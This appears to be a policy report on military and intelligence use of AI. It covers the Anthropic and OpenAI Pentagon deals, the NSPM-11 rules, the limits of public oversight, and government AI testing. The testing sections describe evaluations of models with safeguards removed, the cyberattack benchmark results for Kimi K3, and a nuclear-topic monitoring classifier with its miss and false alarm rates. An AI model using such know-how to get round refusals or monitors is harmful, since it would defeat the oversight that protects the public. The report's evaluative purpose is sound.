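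OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause allowing use "for all lawful purposes", subject to law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. The company also says it has three red lines, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* lists as mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. CDO Magazine (2026) reports that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract.

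| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's deal, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | All but a short list of forbidden uses | All lawful purposes, with three red lines |
| Safeguards | Training, and a monitor that cannot block requests | Training, and classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Supplier's view of use | None directly | Enough, OpenAI claims, to verify its red lines independently |
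| Power to stop a use | None after delivery, apart from trained refusals | Possible through the safeguards OpenAI runs in the cloud |

OpenAI therefore accepted the wording that Anthropic had rejected, but claimed to have more technical control than Anthropic had. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. The blog longform.social compared the public statements and found neither a signed contract nor a Pentagon statement listing the same red lines.

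Elon Musk's xAI had signed an agreement by late February, and Google was reportedly close to one, according to Common Dreams. More than 100 Google employees asked their company for limits like Anthropic's. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that by June the Pentagon had also signed classified deals with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

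### The NSPM-11 clause and the termination rule

NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), made the Pentagon's position in this dispute general policy. It orders agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

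The clause concerns what a company is able to do, so a remote off switch would breach it even if the company never used the switch. Claude Gov had no such switch, so it may already have complied in that respect. OpenAI's arrangement is less clearly compliant, because a company that runs and updates classifiers can block requests. The government could approve the classifiers in advance, but OpenAI would then no longer decide alone what they block. It is also unclear whether a trained refusal or a contractual ban counts as the ability to "prevent use".

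The Next Web points out that a company could not withdraw a model on its own even if it had safety concerns. If the headquarters' supplier discovered that its model drops the word "not" from some translated reports, it could warn the Army but could not suspend or repair the model without approval. Requiring approval makes sense, since a sudden shutdown during an operation could get soldiers killed. But NSPM-11 sets no deadline for officials to respond to such a warning and does not require them to pass it on to other agencies that use the model.

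Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency can terminate for default, which treats the supplier as having broken the contract, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Crowell & Moring reads the rule as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A single refusal hardly amounts to a repeated pattern, but agencies make the initial decision on whether a company's conduct qualifies.

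Agency heads may grant waivers of up to one year when national security requires them. The permitted grounds include "test and evaluation arrangements", so the NSA could keep testing a model after the Pentagon stopped buying from its maker. Agency heads must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. NSPM-11 does not require them to tell Congress or the public, so outsiders may not know which companies' models the government still tests under waivers.

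### Who should decide what is allowed

The government argues that decisions about war belong to elected leaders and the commanders who answer to them. Voters can't remove a chief executive whose limits they dislike. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His department's best evidence is Michael's sworn account of a meeting in December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to approve an exception.

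Critics reply that a contract allowing "any lawful use" restrains an agency only where a law already does. If no statute forbids an agency from buying location records and using AI to assemble them into profiles, doing so is a lawful use. The main restrictions on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Without the supplier's limits in such areas, the agency that wants the capability decides whether to use it. Civil liberties groups were concerned about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and former defense secretary Leon Panetta and a group of retired senior officers filed briefs supporting the company.

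The government is right that a company should not set military policy, and Anthropic largely concedes this in its statement. But this does not answer the critics' objection that elected legislators have not decided these questions either. Winning in court would not preserve Anthropic's limits, because even the California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes. The Pentagon could therefore replace Claude with a model whose maker accepts any lawful use.

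### Whether private terms can replace testing rules

A usage policy can forbid some uses of a system without measuring how well the system performs the permitted ones. The headquarters could obey every term in its contract and still circulate inaccurate summaries. Anthropic's refusal to allow Claude's use in autonomous weapons came closest to a testing rule, because it was based on what the company knew of Claude's failures. A testing rule would also specify how reliable Claude had to be for that use and who would check.

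Private contract terms are also easy to negotiate away or avoid. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in negotiation, and a buyer who dislikes the rest can go to a competitor or adapt an open-source model. People harmed by a forbidden use will usually not know that the term exists, and would struggle to enforce a contract they are not party to.

Suppliers' terms are still useful because suppliers often know their models' weaknesses better than any buyer. Anthropic's refusal also started a public debate about military uses of AI that the Pentagon might otherwise have settled in private. But other companies may now hesitate to follow its example. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar action against them without prior findings or process.

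## What the public, courts and legislatures can find out

In a hypothetical case, Nadia, a US citizen, flies abroad every year to see her parents. An intelligence agency's software scores travellers for links to terrorism, and it gives her a high score because her new phone number used to belong to a suspect. The agency flags her to border officers, who now search her bags and phone on every trip without telling her why. Careful testing might show that the software often makes this mistake, but Nadia cannot see any test results and does not know the software exists.

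People outside an agency can learn about its AI in several ways, most of which work much better for a benefits office than for an intelligence service.

### Public registers of AI uses

The US government's inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI, and agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The inventory excludes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies entirely, and other agencies leave out AI in national security systems. The number of agencies that contributed is unclear, since Government Executive counts 56 and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41.

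Nadia could look up the border agency's own tools, but not the score behind her searches. The entries also reveal little about the tools' quality. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to state whether they tested a high-impact system before deploying it, but not what the test found. Brookings found that agencies left out some of the required risk information for more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses.

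Agencies also decide which uses count as high-impact. Between 2024 and 2025 they downgraded 32 uses, including machine-learning tools that sort threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of these cases, they said AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the Biden administration's AI policies, said it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI was the main basis (quoted in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). For example, an officer might search someone partly because of an AI score and partly because the person seemed nervous.

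OMB lets an agency withhold an inventory entry only if law or government-wide policy supports doing so, and the agency must still publish any details it can release. It may not withhold an entry to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to avoid embarrassment. The Pentagon is exempt from the inventory but must publish summaries of any waivers it grants from M-25-21's minimum practices. The public may therefore learn of a Pentagon system from these summaries only if the system skipped a safety practice.

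European registers have similar gaps. The EU AI Act's database will list high-risk systems for policing, migration and border control in a section that only the Commission and national authorities can read. British government departments publish records of their algorithms, but the intelligence agencies do not.

### Freedom of information requests

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records. If the agency withholds documents, a judge can read them privately and order their release, except for properly classified information. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records, which is called a Glomar response. Nadia would probably receive that reply if she asked for her score. The law covers only existing records, so if the agency never measured its error rate, it has no figure to release.

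Even records that the government must publish can arrive late. In March 2026 a secret court renewed the Section 702 programme, under which intelligence agencies make American technology companies hand over foreigners' communications. A senator said the court had "found major compliance problems". *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the deadline for publishing the ruling passed on 13 September. The privacy group EPIC requested the ruling in October, and the intelligence director's office agreed to hurry but stopped replying. EPIC sued on 24 November. Congress must meanwhile decide whether to renew the programme, which expires in March 2027.

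Britain's Freedom of Information Act does not apply to the intelligence agencies. Government departments can also refuse to release any information that came from those agencies or relates to them, however strong the public interest.

In the EU, commercial secrecy can keep information about border AI from the public as effectively as national security can. iBorderCtrl was an EU-funded research project in which an animated border guard questioned travellers while software looked for signs of lying in their faces. In 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German politician who joined the European Parliament the following year, requested the project's ethical and legal assessments, among other documents. The EU agency that funded the project withheld many of them to protect the companies' commercial interests. In 2021 the EU's General Court ordered the agency to release some general material but let it withhold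 information about the particular technology. Breyer lost his appeal in 2023, and a narrower national security exemption would not have changed the outcome.

Governments have also cited national security to withhold information about systems that have little to do with it. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) reports that Serbia gave this reason for refusing to show an algorithm for welfare benefits to its equality commissioner, who could not overrule the government. Spain used the same argument to withhold the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. Civio, a civil society group, requested the code in 2018, and in 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to provide it.

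### Lawsuits by affected people

To sue in a US federal court, Nadia must show that the government harmed her. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was certain to do so. The searches Nadia has undergone give her a stronger case against the border agency, but she has no evidence that software prompted them. How much she can learn depends on how the government uses her score.

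| Event | What Nadia can learn | What she can challenge |
|---|---|---|
| The agency scores her | Nothing | Nothing in practice |
| Border officers search her | That they searched her, but not why | The searches, through a complaint to the Department of Homeland Security, which need not reveal whether she is on a list |
| An airline refuses to let her board | Whether she is on the No Fly List, and sometimes a summary of the reasons | Her place on the list, first with the department and then in court |
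| Prosecutors charge her with a crime | Whether they plan to use evidence from foreign intelligence surveillance | The legality of the surveillance, but rarely the accuracy of a score |

In January 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, because she was on the No Fly List. She learned why only after years of litigation, when it emerged at a trial in late 2013 that an FBI agent had ticked the wrong boxes on a form. A judge can easily understand that mistake, but finding the fault in Nadia's score would take an expert with access to the model and its data, and courts have no such experts on staff.

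The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence it considers too dangerous to disclose, and a judge may dismiss a case that cannot go on without that evidence. The modern doctrine comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three widows sued after a bomber crashed while testing secret electronic equipment, and the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the accident report, which the justices had not read. When the report became public decades later, it described an engine fire and maintenance failures but contained little about the equipment.

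### Data protection authorities

The United States has no data protection authority with power over federal agencies. The Privacy Act of 1974 lets citizens and permanent residents see and correct their government records, but agencies can exempt classified files. *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* (Bloch-Wehba, 2026) calls for wider coverage and independent oversight.

People in the EU have an option that Nadia lacks. Under a 2022 executive order, they can complain through their national authority about how US intelligence agencies handled their data after it was transferred to the US. A special review court can order a correction, but it does not tell the person who complained whether anyone spied on them.

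European data protection authorities often employ technologists, and they can demand documents and order an organisation to delete data. In 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor ordered Europol to delete data about people with no established link to crime. National law determines what powers data protection authorities have over intelligence services. France's authority can check some security files on a person's behalf, but may tell that person only that it has done so. Britain's Information Commissioner supervises the intelligence services, but they can rely on a national security exemption from people's right to see their data and from the commissioner's powers.

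### Inspectors general and oversight boards

An inspector general is an internal watchdog at a US agency who reports to its head and to Congress. Inspectors general at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies can read classified test results and demand documents from officials. An inspector general could check a thousand of the software's flags and count how many led to a real suspect, although Nadia might never see the result. An agency head can stop some inquiries on national security grounds, but Congress must be told.

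Presidents can also remove these officials. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* reports that Mark Greenblatt, a former inspector general of the Interior Department, called the firings an "existential threat" to independent oversight.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is a five-member US body that examines counterterrorism programmes. Its members can read classified material, but the board can only recommend changes, not order them. Defense One (2025) credits it with a major role in exposing abuses of Section 702. In January 2025 the White House fired two members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The board lost its quorum, and it also lost technical expertise because Felten is a computer scientist. With one Republican member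 left, it could not open or close projects, though staff could continue approved work, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

A federal judge ruled the firings unlawful in May 2025 (JURIST, *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired*, 2025). The appeals court suspended his order on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The case was still in court in November 2026, when James (2026) urged the judges to side with the board members (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*). The board members' case has been harder to win since June 2026, when the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot protect the heads of most independent agencies from dismissal without cause (EPIC, 2026).

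The board still publishes staff reports, and these can still criticise an agency. One from 2026, listed on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats "lacks rigor and clarity". Another concludes that recent reforms to Section 702 have helped privacy. Outsiders cannot weigh that conclusion against the senator's remark about compliance problems until the government releases the court's ruling.

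Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner has judges, inspectors and a panel of technical advisers, and can inspect the intelligence agencies' surveillance work. The commissioner must tell people about a serious error that affected them if disclosure is in the public interest. A score that was wrong through an honest mistake might not count as such an error, because the duty concerns breaches of the surveillance rules.

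### Legislative committees

The intelligence committees in Congress receive classified briefings and can issue subpoenas. They also control budgets, so an agency that refuses to explain its software risks losing the funding for that software. But members usually cannot discuss what they learn in public, and few staff could audit a model.

Congress can also ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditor, to investigate. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) drew on the inventories of 11 agencies. In an earlier review of 23 civilian agencies, GAO recommended that 15 correct or complete their inventories. That review left out the Pentagon because GAO had recently reported on AI there.

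Legislators do not always use these powers. In June 2026, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* described Congress as "missing in action" on the risks of advanced models, although it could hold hearings, open investigations and set binding cybersecurity standards.

In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament can see secret material, but ministers can withhold some of it. The European Parliament has even less power because it cannot compel national governments to give evidence, and several told its 2022–23 inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware very little.

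| Channel | Technical staff | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | None who check entries | Omits the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and national security systems | Will omit national security AI and hide police and border entries | Omits intelligence agencies |
| Information request | Few | Courts can order release, except of properly classified records | Courts can order release by EU bodies, which may refuse on security grounds | Intelligence agencies are outside the law |
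| Lawsuit | Courts depend on experts | Courts can compel evidence unless the state secrets privilege applies | Depends on the country; some courts read secret files | A special tribunal reads secret files |
| Data protection authority | Often some | None for federal agencies | Can compel disclosure, but powers over intelligence services vary | Can compel disclosure unless the security exemption applies |
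| Inspector general or auditor | Some | Reads classified files, but some agency heads can stop inquiries | EU auditors cannot inspect national intelligence services | The state auditor examines spending, with limits on secret work |
| Intelligence oversight body | Varies | PCLOB reads classified files but has one member | National bodies with differing powers | The commissioner can inspect surveillance work |
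| Legislative committee | Few | Can issue subpoenas and receive secret briefings | The European Parliament cannot compel governments | Ministers can withhold some material |

### What European courts require of secret surveillance

Britain and all EU member states must also comply with the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, decided in May 2021, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but required safeguards. A body independent of the government must approve an operation at the outset. The agency must assess at every stage whether its actions are necessary and proportionate, and independent bodies must supervise the operation and review it afterwards.

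The British system failed on three points. A minister, rather than an independent body, approved the warrants. Warrant applications did not describe the categories of search terms that analysts would use. Analysts could use search terms linked to a particular person, such as an email address, without prior internal approval. Parliament had already replaced much of this system in 2016.

The court held that a remedy can work even if agencies do not notify everyone they watch, provided that an independent body can examine the secret material and make binding decisions, such as ordering an agency to destroy data.

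A person in Britain can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without proving that anyone has watched them. If they lose, the tribunal tells them only that it has not ruled in their favour, which could mean either that no agency had a file on them or that the agency acted lawfully. In France, a special panel of the highest administrative court can read secret files and order an agency to delete unlawful entries.

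*Big Brother Watch* is less useful for checking whether software works, because it concerns the legality of interception, and a lawful programme can still produce a wrong score. Its rule on search terms also fits scoring software poorly, since a model that ranks every traveller has no list of names to approve beforehand.

In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on airline passenger records in *Ligue des droits humains*. It barred authorities that screen passengers under EU law from using self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. One reason was that people might be unable to challenge a result that nobody could explain. Prabu and Wisniak report that French authorities have used a company's risk assessments since 2016 to flag travellers by their routes or payment methods. The ruling covers that screening, but it does not directly govern the algorithms that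 French intelligence services have used since 2015 to search communications metadata for signs of terrorism. Prabu and Wisniak call the scope and safeguards of those algorithms opaque.

### The case for secrecy and the replies

Disclosing test results can help an enemy by exposing the software's weaknesses or capabilities. If an agency disclosed that its software gives weight to recycled phone numbers, a terrorist would buy a new number. Publishing a high score on messages from a supposedly secure app would reveal that the agency can read them. In both cases, the harm comes from details about what the software detects and how.

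Governments also use the argument to withhold facts that look harmless. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the US Supreme Court accepted that a foreign intelligence service may piece together small details that reveal little on their own. This concern is reasonable for a series of monthly error rates, which might show when the agency gained a new source of data. But the argument has no obvious limit, since almost any fact could be combined with others to reveal something.

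One answer is partial release, in which an agency could publish a system's general purpose, testing method and rounded error rate while withholding the data sources and the cases it gets wrong. US intelligence officials already publish yearly estimates of the number of foreign targets under Section 702. Partial release is less suitable where a system's existence is genuinely secret.

The pass mark is especially suitable for publication because it is the minimum an agency will accept and doesn't reveal how well a system performs. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that the acceptable level of harm from military AI should be decided through democratic deliberation, not by technologists alone. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who during the Cold War openly proposed a limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million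 people. If an agency published its limit on false flags, legislators could debate how many innocent travellers it may stop to find one suspect.

Cleared reviewers can examine details that a partial release leaves out, including exact failures and Nadia's file, but they may not know what she knows. British courts use security-cleared lawyers called special advocates in some closed hearings. After an advocate has read the secret evidence, the rules severely restrict contact with the person concerned. An advocate in Nadia's case might therefore see a suspicious phone number and never learn that she got the number last spring.

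Delayed publication suits weaknesses an agency has repaired and systems it has retired. Software researchers commonly give a supplier about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Classified records in the United States can stay secret for 25 years or longer, by which time nobody will be using the model. A short delay is harder to defend if the next version has the same flaw, and Nadia faces more searches during any delay.

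Whether the agency should tell Nadia that it flagged her is still an open question. If it told every innocent traveller it had flagged, a real suspect could ask too and interpret silence as a warning. The best compromise is probably an independent body that can correct her file without confirming that it exists, so that Nadia would notice only that the searches had stopped.

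## Joint testing led by civilian institutes

Security agencies rarely let outsiders test their own AI, but they have helped civilian institutes test commercial AI. Under an arrangement the United States adopted in 2024, a civilian institute gets the model from its developer and leads the evaluation, while the security agencies lend experts and equipment.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, founded the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November 2024 and became its chair. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the other founding members were the Pentagon (including the NSA), the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Energy (2024) listed ten of its national laboratories as participants, including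 Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which design nuclear weapons.

The taskforce covers nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities". The last category concerns whether an advanced model could help someone with military work, such as planning an ambush, and does not include the armed forces' own AI. Pentagon experts are well placed to judge whether a model could give such help. Members agreed to develop test methods together, assess risks jointly and hold red-teaming exercises, in which experts try to make a model do harmful things.

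By May 2026, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies, though NIST's updated announcement does not list the new ones. The institute created the taskforce to help carry out NSM-25, and CAISI still convenes it although that memorandum is no longer in force.

CAISI is much smaller than the agencies it convenes. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year. One director lost the job within days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since filled in. CAISI can ask the NSA for an expert's time but has no authority to demand it. Two former officials told AP that the White House now has the centre's staff report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could politicise the findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more money.

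### One model's route through an evaluation

CAISI cannot require a developer to give it access to a model before release, even if the model is unusually good at chemistry and programming, so access depends on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's AI plan.

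The agreements let the government evaluate a model before and after its release. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, and when it refuses to write malicious code, testers cannot tell whether it could have done so. This matters because users often find ways around refusals. Developers therefore "frequently" give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. Tests of these versions estimate what the model could do for someone who had defeated its safeguards, but not how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

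Experts from other agencies may then join the evaluation. A chemist from a national laboratory might read the model's instructions for making a toxic compound and mark the steps that would fail in practice. NIST describes this participation as optional, though it says government evaluators regularly give feedback through TRAINS. Some evaluations may have involved no security agency.

Other tests need a classified facility because the question or the correct answer is secret. NIST says only that the agreements "support" such testing, but Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the three companies' models would undergo it. The number of classified tests is not public. Secrecy also limits what testers can tell the developer afterwards. If the chemist finds that the model can derive something classified, engineers without clearances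 may learn only that the model reveals too much about a certain topic.

The developer decides what to do with the feedback, since CAISI cannot order a repair or delay a release. Developers can still respond quickly. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI's engineers had fixed them within one business day. Engineers can patch a security flaw without retraining the model. Removing dangerous chemistry knowledge from a finished model is much harder, and the company would have to do it a few weeks before launch.

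### More than 40 evaluations and a handful of reports

According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. At least six of its reports on models are public. Two date from late 2024, when it tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British counterpart.

The other four evaluations cover Chinese models. In 2025 NIST published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models, which lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Later that year it published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot AI model. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* summarises the third, from spring 2026. The fourth, on Moonshot's Kimi K3, appeared in July 2026, after NIST had given its total. It is also unclear whether that total includes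 models from companies without a CAISI agreement, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the evaluations is public.

CAISI doesn't need the developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download, and it can publish the results without exposing a partner's secrets. This may be why Chinese models dominate the public reports. As a result, Americans have more government test results on foreign rivals' models than on the models most of them use. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew a conclusion about competition rather than danger from the first DeepSeek report, saying it made clear that "American AI dominates".

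NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is more useful for judging danger. It came out a week after the model's release and four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to let people download it. The American and British institutes ran two main tests.

The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest downloadable model at hacking. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

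The second test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven.

The simulated network had no defenders, its designers had deliberately left a route through it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Kimi K3's one success therefore suggests that it could attack a small, badly protected network if someone gave it a way in, but provides little evidence about its chances against a bank.

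The institutes also place models on a common scale, using a method adapted from exam scoring. Each 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should succeed about ten times in eleven. Kimi K3's score has a wider margin of error than other models' scores because the institutes had to estimate it from ExploitBench alone. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

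The testers switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. They found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The report mentions no help from the NSA or any other security agency. ABC News reports that by August members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing such results.

### The nuclear risk classifier

The clearest public example of what a security agency can add came from a project between the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and Anthropic. The NNSA, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for US nuclear weapons, began assessing Anthropic's models in April 2024, before TRAINS existed. Its staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had built a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into concerning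 and harmless ones.

The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could share everything it knew. The agency therefore wrote a list of indicators that help to distinguish talk of weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use the indicators without learning the secrets behind them.

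Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial prompts that it generated from examples supplied by the NNSA. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle. In preliminary testing the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts and raised no false alarms. It labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly.

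Every error the classifier made was a missed weapons prompt. The misses were 5.2 percent of the weapons prompts and 3.8 percent of all prompts, so nearly three-quarters of the test set must have concerned weapons. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts could still have an actual false alarm rate of almost 4 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

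A low false alarm rate matters because almost all real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless. Suppose users have 100,000 harmless conversations and ten dangerous ones. At a rate of 1 percent, the classifier would flag 1,000 harmless conversations along with nine or ten dangerous ones.

The test may also have been too easy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used artificial prompts for both training and testing. It is unclear how much the two sets differed, and a classifier usually does better on examples that resemble its training data.

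Anthropic then ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic, where it did raise false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's own red team who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately alarming, and someone trying to build a weapon would probably be more careful. Anthropic's announcement gave no detection or false alarm rate for real traffic.

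The division of knowledge that made the project possible also makes it harder to check. The NNSA saw invented prompts rather than users' conversations, and Anthropic saw the indicators but not the classified knowledge behind them. If the agency left an indicator off the list because it was too secret, the classifier might miss it and Anthropic would not know why. Still, a company working alone would have had to guess at many of the indicators. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could copy it.

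### Britain's AI Security Institute

Like CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, but it works with defence and intelligence bodies through separate partnerships. It reports funding of £66 million a year, about eight times CAISI's budget, and more than 100 technical staff.

In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, said the institute works closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research body. Together they assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, meaning knowledge that could help make either a medicine or a weapon. The institute also draws on the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. According to Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research*, all of them are partners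 in that laboratory, along with several universities. Staff also move between these bodies. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director in mid-2026, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer.

Kyle's letter also explained why the UK government had just changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security". The institute would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and leave bias and freedom of speech to others in his department. The government also added a team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on studying criminal misuse. This focus suits the institute's security partners, but it now excludes problems such as a model treating job applicants unfairly.

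The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, interpreted the Dstl partnership as a sign of a government turn towards using frontier AI in defence. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* also warned that such models bring cyber vulnerabilities. Kyle's letter describes a narrower task, in which defence scientists help to find out what advanced models can do. But the letter gives the UK institute no role in testing the AI that the Ministry of Defence uses, so it does not address AI Now's warning.

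The AI Security Institute has published results on leading American and Chinese models. In 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had improved significantly at multi-step simulated cyberattacks. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was evaluating the newest models and working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

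Like CAISI, the institute relies on developers to give it access voluntarily, and the US government has shown that it can interrupt that access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, cite a Politico report that in September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The companies restored access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests, which a longer interruption would stop. They also want it to develop other work, such as helping British testing firms and studying ways to verify developers' claims. Other countries' institutes and independent evaluators already use its free testing software, Inspect, and could keep using it even if the institute lost early access.

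### Public testing that continues at NIST

NIST also runs open tests that involve no classified material. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform that scores models from any developer that accepts the rules (NIST, 2026). NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs it, separately from CAISI. In the first three tasks, listed on NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, models analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

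AITE keeps its test data in a sealed environment. A developer that has seen a test can train a model on the answers, deliberately or by accident, and the score then measures memory more than skill. The programme has promised in its road map to use common data and scoring for everyone, so developers can also see how their models compare with others. A company that sells to the Army could presumably enter its model, but a good score on genomics images would be weak evidence of how well the model handles drone footage.

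NIST has continued other public work on testing since the NSA gained its leading role in cyber testing in June 2026. In August it asked for comments on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft guide to planning evaluations for different uses of AI. Its draft on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), followed in November. Both drafts help people design tests but don't include results for any particular model.

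In October 2026 Scale AI, a private partner of CAISI, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. The two developed it together, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally answered half of the questions correctly. The best answered about 67 percent correctly. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models did not refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit. Models usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the data private so that developers can't train on it.

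### What the agencies contributed

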